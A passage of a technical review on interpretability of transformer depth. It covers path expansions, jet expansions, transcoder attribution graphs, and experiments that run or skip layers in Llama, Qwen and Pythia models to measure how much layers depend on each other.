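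The researchers then measured how far each layer turns the vector in the residual stream. In Pythia-410m, an open model with 24 layers, the first and last layers turned it by almost a right angle, while the middle layers each turned it by about 0.45 radians (26 degrees). This pattern held for 99.6% of tokens. The vectors for the rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers. The average turn was smaller in deeper Pythia models, roughly in inverse proportion to depth.

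Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence against compositional assembly in most layers. Under compositional assembly, they expected easy tokens to stop changing early, and deeper models to add new kinds of processing after similar early layers. They also found that the changes made by neighbouring layers were only weakly correlated, which doesn't fit a smooth process.

To distinguish between the remaining two accounts, they trained small networks of 6 to 48 MLP blocks to imitate a random network of 128 blocks. When the larger network's blocks all shared the same weights, so that it followed a smooth process, the small networks' depth exponent began near 1 and rose to about 3 as training converged. When the larger network's blocks had independent weights, the exponent stayed close to 1, and the small networks' layers made even, nearly uncorrelated changes like those in the language models.

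The difference follows from how the errors add up. In averaging, each of ℓ layers estimates the whole transformation and contributes 1/ℓ of its own error. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so it shrinks as 1/ℓ. In a smooth process, each layer's error from taking a finite step is about 1/ℓ². If these errors are independent, their sum shrinks as 1/ℓ^(3/2) and the loss shrinks as 1/ℓ³.

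The evidence for averaging is indirect. Smooth processes also gave an exponent near 1 when the small networks were not fully trained, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The small networks also had no attention. The most important limitation for path order is that the researchers tested compositional assembly less thoroughly than the other explanations. They rejected it based on the language models' behaviour alone and didn't train a small network that had to compose its layers. A layer can make a small change in a new direction and still depend completely on what earlier layers wrote.

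### Why averaging doesn't imply that low orders dominate

The small turns in Pythia-410m don't by themselves make long paths negligible. Turning a vector by 0.45 radians without changing its length takes a change of about 0.45 times that length. If e is 0.45 in each of the 22 middle layers, orders 0 to 2 hold only 26% of the squared size even when the directions are unrelated. If the changes align, those orders hold less than 2% of the total.

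The effect of depth also depends on alignment. Suppose the number of middle layers doubles to 44 and the step halves to 0.225, following the trend Liu and colleagues found. The share of orders 0 to 2 then rises from 26% to 64% if the layers' changes point in unrelated directions, which shifts the balance towards short paths, but stays below 2% if the changes are aligned. These figures assume that a path loses strength at each layer in proportion to the size of the layer's total change, which nobody has tested in these models.

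Averaging means that many layers do similar work, while path order depends on whether a layer works on the embedding or on what earlier layers wrote. Order 1 is enough if 32 similar layers each estimate the answer from the embedding, but also if 32 heads read only the embedding and each stores different word associations, which involves no averaging.

Averaging can also happen along longer paths. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups that do different work, with averaging inside each group. They traced how Pythia-12b completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". One group of layers appeared to retrieve information about the Space Needle, and a later group extracted the city.

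A 32-layer network could have two such groups of 16 layers, where each layer in the first group contributes a sixteenth of the retrieved information and each layer in the second converts a sixteenth of it into the answer. The answer would then arrive along 16 × 16 = 256 paths of order 2, each carrying 1/256 of it. Truncation at order 1 would remove the answer completely, although adding layers to either group would still reduce errors by averaging. Deleting one layer would weaken the answer by only a sixteenth, so the network would also withstand the deletion test that Veit and colleagues used.

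Everett thinks the loss results suggest that language models operate close to the ensemble regime, but points to evidence that depth matters more on other tasks. In synthetic problems that require several steps of reasoning, deeper transformers beat shallower, wider ones with at least as many parameters. Small steps at the start of training also don't necessarily prevent layers from learning to build on each other. Everett cites experiments in which transformers with unusually small initial weights, and hence the weakest long paths, were the ones that learned to combine functions instead of memorizing the answers.

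## Expansions through MLP layers

The exact sum over paths can't be extended through MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W_I to get the inputs of its neurons, applies an activation function f to each neuron separately, and multiplies the results by a matrix W_O. The multiplications are linear, but f is not, so f(a + b) generally differs from f(a) + f(b) and the layer's output doesn't split into one part for each incoming path.

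### Dividing a neuron's output

ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from the direct path and −1 from a path through one attention head. The neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 1) = 2, and how much of that output is credited to each path depends on the rule used to divide it.

| Rule | Direct path | Single-head path | Sum |
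|---|---|---|---|
| Output when the path is the only input | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Output lost when the path is removed | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Slope of f frozen at its value for this input | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Average over both orders of adding the paths | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 |

Unlike the first two rules, the last two give shares that add up to the output. But their shares differ, so adding up to the output isn't enough to determine what a path contributes. The integrated-gradient scores that researchers have used for paths in a vision transformer come from another such rule.

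Freezing the slope is the closest equivalent of freezing an attention pattern. For any one input, a ReLU neuron either passes on the value it receives or outputs 0, so an experimenter who records which neurons are on can treat the whole layer as linear. The path sum is then exact for that input, but it can mispredict the effect of removing a path. Without the direct path, the frozen neuron would output −1, while the real neuron would switch off and output 0.

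Some neurons respond only to combinations of paths. A neuron with a bias of −3 that receives 2 from each of two paths outputs ReLU(4 − 3) = 1, but with either path alone it would output 0. Any rule that divides the output between the two paths hides the fact that both are required.

### Linear paths on either side of a neuron

Elhage and colleagues keep the exact expansion up to the activation function and resume it afterwards. In a one-layer transformer, the neurons' inputs are

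(Id ⊗ W_I W_E) + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_I W_OV^h W_E).

The neurons' pre-activations expand in the same way as the logits, with W_I in place of W_U. The first term measures how strongly the current token excites or inhibits each neuron. The other terms measure how strongly an earlier token does so if a given head attends to it. After the activation function, the matrix W_U W_O gives each neuron's effect on every logit. This step is linear for the final MLP layer of any transformer, apart from layer normalization.

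In a deeper model, the output of one MLP layer also enters later ones, so the trace has to stop at each neuron and start again. The result is informative only if someone can identify what each neuron responds to. Elhage and colleagues had little success identifying this, except for neurons about 5% of the way through a model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

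### Jet expansions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*, continue the expansion through non-linear layers with a modified Taylor series. A Taylor series approximates a smooth function f around a chosen point c, called the centre:

f(x) ≈ f(c) + f′(c)(x − c) + ½ f″(c)(x − c)² + …

A jet of order k keeps the terms up to the k-th power. The order-0 jet is the value at the centre, and the order-1 jet is the tangent line. In a network, x and c are vectors and the derivatives are matrices or larger arrays, but the definition is the same.

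Suppose a layer's input x is the sum of several parts x_1, …, x_N, such as the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. The method expands f around each part separately, evaluates every expansion at the full input x, and takes a weighted average:

f(x) = Σ_i w_i J^k f(x_i)(x) + δ.

Here J^k f(x_i) is the jet of order k centred on x_i, and the weights w_i are nonnegative and sum to one. The experimenter can calculate the remainder δ by subtracting the weighted average of the jets from the true output. The equation is therefore always exact, but it is only useful for explaining the model if δ is small.

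For the neuron that receives 3 and −1, the centres are those two values, and the full input and the correct output are both 2.

| Taylor order | Expansion around 3 | Expansion around −1 | Average with equal weights | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the Taylor order k makes the remainder larger in these expansions. A Taylor series is normally accurate because its centre is close to x, but here the centre is only one of the parts that sum to x. Its distance from x is the size of the sum of the other parts, which needn't be small. Chen and colleagues therefore present their expansions as ways to rewrite a network, not as approximations that improve with k.

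The accuracy also depends on the choice of weights. If the expansion around 3 gets all the weight, order 1 is exact. In a later version, *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove that networks whose only non-linearities are ReLUs always have an exact first-order expansion if the weights can change with the input. An exact expansion isn't guaranteed at order 0. If a neuron receives 1 from each of two paths, every weighted average at order 0 is 1, but the neuron outputs 2. The theorem doesn't apply to language models, because they also contain softmax and normalization steps.

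Even an exact expansion may not separate the paths. The first-order term centred on the direct path's 3 is 3 + (−1), which includes the head's −1. A first-order term is labelled by its centre, but its value can also depend on every other input.

To expand a whole network, the method repeats the split at every block. After the first block, the stream has two parts, the embedding and the block's output. The second block's output splits into one term centred on each of these parts, which makes four parts. Each further block doubles the count, so L blocks give 2^L paths, or about 4.3 billion for 32 blocks. The final normalization before the unembedding is also non-linear, so the method divides its output among these paths too. If the blocks are linear and k is at least 1, the remainder vanishes and the result is the ordinary path sum.

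Taylor order and path order are independent. Taylor order determines how closely each expansion approximates a non-linear function near its centre, while path order is the number of heads that information passes through. Jets of order 0 can follow a path through every layer, just as jets of order 5 can follow the direct path. Raising the Taylor order k from 0 to 1 therefore does not add longer paths to the sum.

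### Agreement with language models

Chen and colleagues applied the method to models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Llama and OLMo families. They compared the logits from their expansions with the models' own logits. The cosine similarity, averaged over 100 sentences, was close to 1 for several GPT models, but it varied with model family and size. In an example with GPT-Neo 2.7B, the expansion and the model agreed on the most likely token at every position shown.

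These comparisons used two other expansions instead of the one into 2^L paths. The first, the joint jet lens, uses each block's actual output as a centre. It splits only the final normalization into terms for each block, so each term still combines paths of many orders, as in the coarser sum over components. The second expands around the residual stream partway through the model. At Taylor order 0, it equals the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding to an intermediate stream. We therefore can't infer from the high similarity how well a sum of short paths would match the model.

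Cosine similarity is also a lenient measure because it ignores scale. Doubling every logit gives a cosine similarity of 1 with the original logits but makes the predicted probabilities much more extreme. In the GPT-Neo example, the researchers had also optimized the weights, which partly fits the expansion to the output it is meant to reproduce.

### Bigrams and trigrams from the shortest paths

Researchers can evaluate the shortest jet paths without any text. A path that avoids attention depends only on the current token, so running it on every token in the vocabulary gives a complete table of bigram scores. For bigrams, Chen and colleagues used the direct path and paths through a single MLP layer, which all have path order 0. For trigrams, they used paths through one attention head and no MLP layer, which have order 1.

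The tables suggested roles for particular components. In OLMo-7B, the path through the third MLP layer promotes adding "-ing" to the current token, and one first-layer head promotes phrases of the form "for … purposes". To check these roles, the researchers removed the components and measured the logits they were supposed to raise. All the logits fell. Removing one MLP layer in Llama-2-7B lowered the logits of "-ing" and "-ity" by 9.69 and 11.93. For four first-layer heads in OLMo-7B, the falls ranged from 0.157 down to 0.0001, and the smallest is weak evidence for any role. Removing a whole component also removes the longer paths through it, so even a large fall could come from those paths.

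Chen and colleagues also used these tables to track training, extracting them from OLMo-7B at points over 555,000 training steps. The top bigrams began as nonsense such as "ICUirling", and the ten strongest settled around step 200,000. The model kept acquiring its final bigrams steadily even though its loss improved little after the first 50,000 steps.

In a comparison of two Llama models, behaviour changed while the shortest paths hardly did. Llama-2-7B-chat is a version of Llama-2-7B that Meta trained further on human feedback. It scores 0 on a toxicity benchmark, compared with 21.25 for the original, but the total probability of toxic bigrams fell only 2%, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. Chen and colleagues conclude that the further training hid the model's toxic knowledge without removing it, and the most explicit prompts produced toxic text 84% of the time in the chat model, compared with 88%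 in the original. If so, most of the change in behaviour comes from computation that these bigram paths leave out. However, the bigram measure relies on a list of keywords, so it could miss other changes in the short paths.

### Replacing MLP layers with transcoders

Another approach stops the trace at each MLP layer, as Elhage and colleagues did, but replaces the neurons with units that are easier to interpret. A transcoder is a separately trained layer that reads an MLP layer's input and predicts its output. It has a large number of units, called features, but only a few are active at a time, and researchers can often describe what makes a feature active. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how to build a linear path graph for one prompt:

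1. Replace each MLP layer with its transcoder.
2. Add the difference between the MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction as a fixed error term. The model now behaves exactly as before on this prompt.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalization scales.
4. Calculate the effect of each active feature on the inputs of later features and on the logits.

The features themselves are still non-linear, but the input to each feature is now a simple sum. If a_s is the activation of an earlier feature s, and w_(s→t) is its weight on feature t for this prompt, the input to t is

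Σ_s a_s w_(s→t),

where the sum also includes the token embeddings and the error terms. The features, embeddings, errors and logits become the nodes of a graph, with one link for each term.

Ameisen and colleagues define each link in this graph as the sum over all routes between two features through attention heads and skip connections. One link can therefore contain routes through no heads, one head or many heads in a row. The length of a path counts only its links, so it is not the same as path order.

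Kamath and colleagues limited each link to one head by breaking the trace at every layer, where they described the residual stream with features. They had also tried replacing the attention layers with a transcoder-like layer and adding features at the output of every attention layer, but both methods let errors build up in the stream. Using features of the residual stream reduces these errors but makes the links through MLP layers nonlinear.

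### Path lengths in transcoder graphs

Ameisen and colleagues measured how much influence travels along paths of each length in an 18-layer language model. They took the absolute value of every link and scaled the links into each node to sum to one. A path's influence is the product of its scaled links. For example, if a logit gets 0.6 of its input directly from an embedding and 0.4 from a feature whose only input is that embedding, the average path length, weighted by influence, is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 links.

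They used two kinds of transcoder. A per-layer transcoder predicts the output of one MLP layer. Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

| Transcoder (10 million features) | Average path length | Share of influence that starts at the tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 2.3 | 61% |
| Per-layer | 3.7 | 37% |

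The last column is the replacement score. The rest of the influence starts at error terms, which have no inputs in the graph, so the length figures describe only the part that the transcoders explain. These figures favour short paths, because a longer path has more links at which influence can be lost to errors. If a fifth of every node's input came from errors, a path of one link would keep 80% of its influence and a path of four links only 41%. That fraction is about right, because Ameisen and colleagues report that features and tokens together account for 80% of the inputs to influential nodes in one kind of graph and 78% in the other.

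Error terms would also undermine truncation by path length. An error in a late layer depends on everything the earlier layers computed, but it enters the graph as a starting point. If the errors are kept, a sum over one-link paths could therefore contain computation of almost any depth.

Absolute values create a further problem, because two strong paths that cancel each other both count in full. The figures therefore measure the amount of activity along paths of each length, which may differ from those paths' net contribution to the prediction.

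Path length depends strongly on the transcoder, as the gap between 2.3 and 3.7 shows. When the model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph merges them into features in layer 1. Merging makes the graph easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide steps the original model takes.

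*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network whose weights were set by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second layer combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features had become a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder's graph therefore shows two separate one-step circuits, even though the real circuit needs two steps and breaks when the second layer's only neuron is removed.

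Training encourages this shortcut because it penalizes active features. An already active first-layer feature can write to another layer with little added penalty, while activating a new feature in the second layer adds more. The same bias may affect language models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma-2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top prediction came from features in the first two layers of the cross-layer version, but they were spread fairly evenly over depth in the per-layer version. This evidence is indirect because the true circuits in these models are unknown, but an average length of 2.3 could partly reflect the transcoder's training.

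### Replacement error

Without the error terms, the replacement is much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. When they ran the 18-layer model with transcoders and no error terms, its most likely next token matched the original's about 50% of the time. They tested only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

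Larger open models have similar errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. The best method left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, with 360 active features per token across all layers. When every layer had the same number of active features, the error was about 5–12% in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the transcoders distribute the features across layers reduced the error in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Errors in the middle layers are a particular problem for studying path length because they interrupt many of the paths from early features to late ones.

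Using the MLP's own neurons as nodes avoids the error. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that using the complete set of neurons gives a replacement score of 1 but makes the graph far less sparse. When about 10 to 100 units were active, one family of transcoders for Google's Gemma models scored higher than MLP layers restricted to the same number of neurons, but another type of transcoder did not.

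Adding error terms makes the graph exact on the original prompt, but it may still respond incorrectly to a change. Ameisen and colleagues altered activity in one layer of both the model and its error-corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes in the model and the replacement had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Removing long paths from the graph would be a similar alteration, so the rise in loss might differ from the rise in the original model.

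### Pruning the virtual weights of a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson removed individual terms and measured the loss. Their transformer has one layer with four attention heads and an MLP, no layer normalization, and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced the MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out the matrices between tokens, features and logits. This gave about 331 million virtual weights in six families.

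| Virtual weights | Attention heads on the route |
|---|---|
| Token to logit | 0 |
| Token to feature | 0 |
| Feature to logit | 0 |
| Token to logit through a head | 1 |
| Token to feature through a head | 1 |
| Query–key weights | none, as they only set the attention patterns |

Every route from a token to a logit therefore has path order 0 or 1, whether or not it passes through an MLP feature, and the model has no virtual attention heads.

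One of the model's predictions shows how misleading a single path can be. Near the end of "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention path to "ely" and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

A large weight can also have little effect. The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, but other paths usually outweigh it. Turner and colleagues therefore ranked the weights by how much the model's predicted probabilities would change without them, which they estimated over about 537 million tokens. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats (rounded to 0.1 in their summary). Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more. The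 full model's loss is 3.38 nats, compared with 8.32 for a uniform guess.

This ranking sorts terms by their effect, not their path order, so the terms it removes can have order 0 or 1. It shows that most low-order terms in this model are dispensable, but not whether longer paths would be dispensable in a deeper one. The researchers also kept the transcoder's error term throughout, so the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder misses is never pruned. The remaining 15% of virtual weights still number about 50 million, 17 times the original model's parameter count.

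## Removing and measuring dependence between layers in Llama models

Turner and colleagues could list every route through a one-layer model and delete the weak ones. Llama 2 7B has too many routes for this, with 32 layers that each contain 32 attention heads and an MLP. Researchers have instead treated each layer, attention and MLP together, as one unit and measured how much it depends on the outputs of earlier layers. Some remove this dependence and record how much worse the predictions become. Others remove one layer and measure how much the outputs of later layers change.

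### Two layers that read the same input

Let x be the residual stream that enters the first of two neighbouring layers. Write A₁ and F₁ for the first layer's attention and MLP, and A₂ and F₂ for the second's, with normalization included. The first layer adds

u = A₁(x) + F₁(x + A₁(x)),

and the stream after both layers is

y = x + u + A₂(x + **u**) + F₂(x + **u** + A₂(x + **u**)).

Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, wanted to run such layers at the same time on different processors. To do this, they deleted the terms in bold, so that both layers read x:

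ŷ = x + u + A₂(x) + F₂(x + A₂(x)).

The first layer still adds u to the stream for later layers to read, but the second layer can no longer use it.

In the two-layer toy model with one head per layer, this gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9, the same as truncation at order 1. The cut removes more in a real model because the attention patterns aren't frozen. The second layer computes its queries, keys and values from x, so it loses Q- and K-composition as well as V-composition, along with the first layer's MLP output. An induction head in the second layer would stop working if it relied on a previous-token head in the first.

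### Pairs and larger groups in Llama 2 7B

Calvo González and colleagues rearranged stretches of layers in Llama 2 7B without retraining it, then measured perplexity on text from RedPajama, an open training dataset. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 6.2.

| Change | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 0 |
| Layers 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 9.1 | 0.38 |
| Layers 17 to 27 all in parallel | 9.3 | 0.41 |
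| Layers 15 to 25 in random order | 9.1 | 0.38 |

A rise of 0.38 nats means the typical probability of the correct token falls by about a third. The damage is considerable compared with the 0.54-nat gap between the smallest and largest GPT-2, but the altered model still predicts text far better than chance.

These cuts remove every kind of dependence within a group but keep dependence between groups. In the paired model, layers 6 and 7 can still use the output of layers 4 and 5. By the researchers' count, pairing reduces the number of layers in sequence from 32 to 19, which corresponds to 13 pairs, and the single large group reduces it to 23, which corresponds to one group of ten. If we ignore the MLPs, a path survives unless it passes through two attention layers in the same group, so we can find the share of surviving paths by counting.

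| Path order | Share left with 13 pairs | Share left with one group of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 97% | 91% |
| 3 | 92% | 78% |
| 10 | 21% | 9% |
| 16 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Both cuts keep most of the short paths and remove nearly all of the very long ones. If the model's predictions came mainly from paths through 16 or more attention layers, removing over 99% of those paths should have raised the loss by much more than 0.4 nats, unless the removed paths mostly cancelled each other out. The result is therefore evidence against heavy reliance on very long paths, but it doesn't show that orders 0 to 2 are enough, because most order-3 paths and about a fifth of order-10 paths remain in the paired model.

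Some of the rise in loss may also come from how the layers above a group process the altered stream, rather than from the missing paths themselves. Those layers receive a stream unlike any in training and compute new attention patterns from it.

Running layers in threes worked less well than running them in pairs. This fits the expectation of Calvo González and colleagues that the order of neighbouring layers would matter less than the order of distant ones. A group of three also cuts three links between layers, while a pair cuts only one.

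Shuffling a stretch of layers removes some of the dependence between them but also creates new dependence. A random order reverses the order of about half of the pairs, and in each reversed pair, the layer that used to run first now reads the output of the other, instead of the other way round. The shuffled and parallel stretches in the table overlap but are not identical, so their similar scores don't show which change is more harmful.

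Deleting layers did much more damage than running them in parallel. Removing one layer raised perplexity more than running two in parallel did, and the model could lose only a few layers before its predictions became much worse. Averaging the weights of neighbouring layers into one was about as bad as deletion. A deleted layer loses its direct contribution, u in the equations above, which a parallel layer keeps. Much of what the middle layers do therefore reaches later parts of the model without depending on their immediate neighbours. This fits the averaging account of depth, but layers that do unrelated jobs could tolerate the same changes.

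### Skills that average loss can hide

Benchmark results are less favourable than perplexity results. MMLU is a set of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Calvo González and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on both, with longer and longer stretches of paired layers.

| Paired layers | MMLU | HellaSwag |
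|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 78.2% |
| 14 to 28 | 45.3% | 76.7% |
| 12 to 28 | 40.8% | 75.8% |
| 10 to 28 | 35.2% | 73.7% |

Pairing layers 10 to 28 removed half of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU but lowered its HellaSwag score by less than five points. The perplexity result came from pairing a longer stretch, layers 4 to 29, which would probably have hurt MMLU even more. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the benchmarked version adds the attention outputs of both layers before running either MLP. Each MLP therefore receives the other layer's attention output, which the equation for ŷ doesn't allow.

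*Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found, by deleting layers, that early layers matter most for retrieval and for tests based on the likelihood of text, while reasoning and generating text need middle and late layers. A small rise in average loss can therefore accompany a large drop in a particular skill, which the two-layer ablation did not rule out.

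Retraining can restore some of these skills without restoring the connections. In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, pairing layers 13 to 25 reduced MMLU accuracy from 56.1% to 46.9%. A further 8,192 steps of training on ordinary text, which updated only the paired layers, raised accuracy to 53.0%, recovering about two thirds of the loss. The original model relied on dependence within those pairs, but a model with nearly the same weights could regain much of the lost accuracy without it.

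### Fusing MLP layers

*FFN Fusion* (Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) made longer stretches of layers parallel in much larger models. The researchers used an automated search to shrink Llama 3.1 405B to 253 billion parameters. The search removed many attention layers, leaving 50 layers in a row that contained only MLPs. The researchers then divided 49 of these into four groups and gave every MLP in a group the same input. Because the MLPs' outputs are added together, each group is equivalent to one very wide MLP.

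Before any retraining, this reduced the model's MMLU score from 84.2% to 82.8% and its score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, from 8.83 to 8.35. According to Bercovich and colleagues, removing the same 49 layers would have severely damaged the model.

In a 49-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3.1 70B, fusing MLP layers did less harm than removing them. A combined score from MMLU and MT-Bench fell by about 3.5% when 26 MLP layers were fused into three, by 5% when only 15 were removed, and by 8.7% when 20 were removed. Running the MLPs in reverse order did about as little harm as fusing them. For layers 42 to 49, the combined score was 83.5 with the order reversed and 83.7 with the layers fused, compared with 84.7 for the original model.

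Their explanation is that each MLP in these stretches adds a vector that is small relative to the residual stream and hardly changes the stream's direction. The next MLP therefore gets nearly the same input whether or not the previous one has run, and if it responds smoothly, its output will also be nearly the same. The last MLP in each stretch was an exception. Including it in the fused groups reduced the smaller model's MT-Bench score from 8.25 to 7.30.

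This supports the idea that small steps weaken dependence between layers, but it doesn't directly bear on path order, because the fused stretches contain no attention heads.

Layers that still had attention were harder to separate. Bercovich and colleagues measured how much each layer's output changed when they removed another layer, and used the results to pick groups of four layers that depended little on each other. They ran the layers in each group in parallel.

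| Groups of four in parallel | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 8.87 |
| 1 | 80.5% | 8.67 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 8.67 |
| 3 | 77.9% | 8.20 |
| 4 | 56.1% | 6.62 |

Adding the fourth group lowered the MMLU score by more than 20 points. The researchers had added the least dependent groups first, so the drop shows how unevenly dependence is distributed. It doesn't show whether the important links in that group pass through attention or MLPs.

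### Skipping one layer and measuring the others

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured dependence one pair of layers at a time. They first ran a text normally and recorded h_l, the stream that enters layer l. They then ran it again without some earlier layer s, passing the stream past that layer unchanged, and recorded the new stream h̄_l. The effect of layer s on layer l is the relative change in what layer l adds:

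‖(h_(l+1) − h_l) − (h̄_(l+1) − h̄_l)‖ / ‖h_(l+1) − h_l‖.

A value of 0 means layer l adds exactly the same vector as before, and a value of 1 means the change is as large as the original vector. The researchers report the largest value over all positions and texts, because a layer may depend on an earlier one only rarely.

In this test, skipping layer s also changes the layers between s and l, and those changes reach layer l too. To isolate the direct effect, the researchers used a variant that subtracts only the contribution of layer s from the normal input to layer l:

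h̄_l = h_l − (h_(s+1) − h_s).

They then recompute only layer l and don't pass the change on. Their printed formula subtracts h_s, the whole stream at layer s, but their description refers to that layer's contribution. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in the form above.

Adding a third layer to the toy model shows the difference. Suppose that layer's head multiplies its input by 0.3. In a normal run, the first two layers raise the stream from 1 to 2.1, so the third adds 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.63.

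| Test | Third layer reads | Third layer adds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 2.1 | 0.63 | none |
| Skip the first layer | 1.4 | 0.42 | 33% |
| Subtract only the first layer's contribution | 1.6 | 0.48 | 24% |

The direct link, through heads 1 and 3, contributes 0.15, and the path through all three heads contributes the other 0.06. The effect of skipping a layer therefore combines paths of different orders. The local variant isolates the last link but doesn't determine the order of the whole path, because in a deep model the contribution of layer s may itself depend on many earlier layers.

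### The two halves of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues made most of their measurements on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Skipping a layer in the first half often changed later layers greatly. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on later layers, yet it changed the model's predictions about as much as skipping an earlier layer. The researchers conclude that the first half gathers information and builds on it, while the layers in the second half make mostly independent adjustments to the prediction.

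The contrast was sharper when they skipped a layer only up to a certain position in the text and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later computation, except for a few layers at the very top. Information can reach another position only through an attention head, so this test comes closer to measuring path order than the first. If a head in the second half writes something that another second-half head moves to a later token, skipping the first head's layer should change what the second head's layer computes. The small changes suggest that few such virtual heads matter, and that Q- and K-composition between positions within the second half also matters little.

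This would eliminate a much larger share of long paths than of short ones. If every path through two or more attention layers in the second half were negligible, about 75% of order-2 paths would remain, since the other 25% have both heads in that half. Only 0.7% of order-10 paths would remain. The longest remaining paths would still have order 41, with one head in each of the 40 first-half layers and one in the second half, so long paths through the first half could still matter.

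Weak links between layers can add up, just as weak pairs of heads can. Csordás and colleagues skipped only one layer at a time, so their results don't rule out a large combined effect. Running layers 17 to 27 of Llama 2 7B in parallel, all of which are in the second half of the model, raised the loss by 0.41 nats, though that experiment used a different model and measure from theirs.

The local test found a few strong links among many weak ones, and the linked layers were not always close together. Some of these links carry information to later tokens, as induction heads do. A truncation that kept only the strong links might therefore do better than one that kept all short paths, but the researchers did not test this.

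The main measurements used only ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The solutions contain many tokens, but they are all the same kind of text. Each value is the largest effect over all those tokens, so a single unusual token could produce a high value. The high values for the first half are therefore less convincing than the low values for the second half, where no token in the sample produced a large effect.

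The same pattern appeared in the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and, less strongly, in the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers seemed to collect information without building on what other early layers had written at previous tokens, and a single layer around layer 40 combined most of that information. In such a model, information that moves between tokens may pass through fewer heads than the depth of the network suggests.

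Zhang and colleagues ran similar tests, also on ten GSM8K questions, and found that in Llama 3.1 8B and three Qwen3 models, later layers depended most on the middle layers. This is consistent with the final layers having weak effects, but it suggests a smaller role for the earliest layers. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also found that late layers usually have weak effects on later computation in protein language models, so the pattern isn't limited to human language.

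### Whether harder problems use more layers

Suppose a model has to find the capital of the country where an author was born. If it does this before writing anything, a later layer has to use the country that an earlier layer found. Questions with more steps should then make more use of late layers.

Csordás and colleagues looked for this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect:

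d = Σ_l l e_l / Σ_l e_l,

where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

In another test, they erased the stream's contents for one token at one layer by replacing them with an average. For an arithmetic problem, the tokens of early and late steps all stopped mattering around the middle of the network. If the model had worked through the steps in order, the tokens of later steps should have kept mattering into later layers. The researchers conclude that the models don't solve subproblems in earlier layers and then combine the results in later ones.

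However, the depth score can miss this kind of composition. It counts only effects on later positions, so it overlooks layers that build on each other while the model computes a single token. A model that writes out its solution can also read the result of one step from the text before starting the next. A longer problem then needs more tokens but may not need more layers per token.

Reasoning-trained models offer a test of this explanation because they learn to write long solutions. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) compares Qwen 2.5 models with versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. One measure it uses is the layer at which the network switches from mostly erasing what is in the residual stream to reinforcing it.

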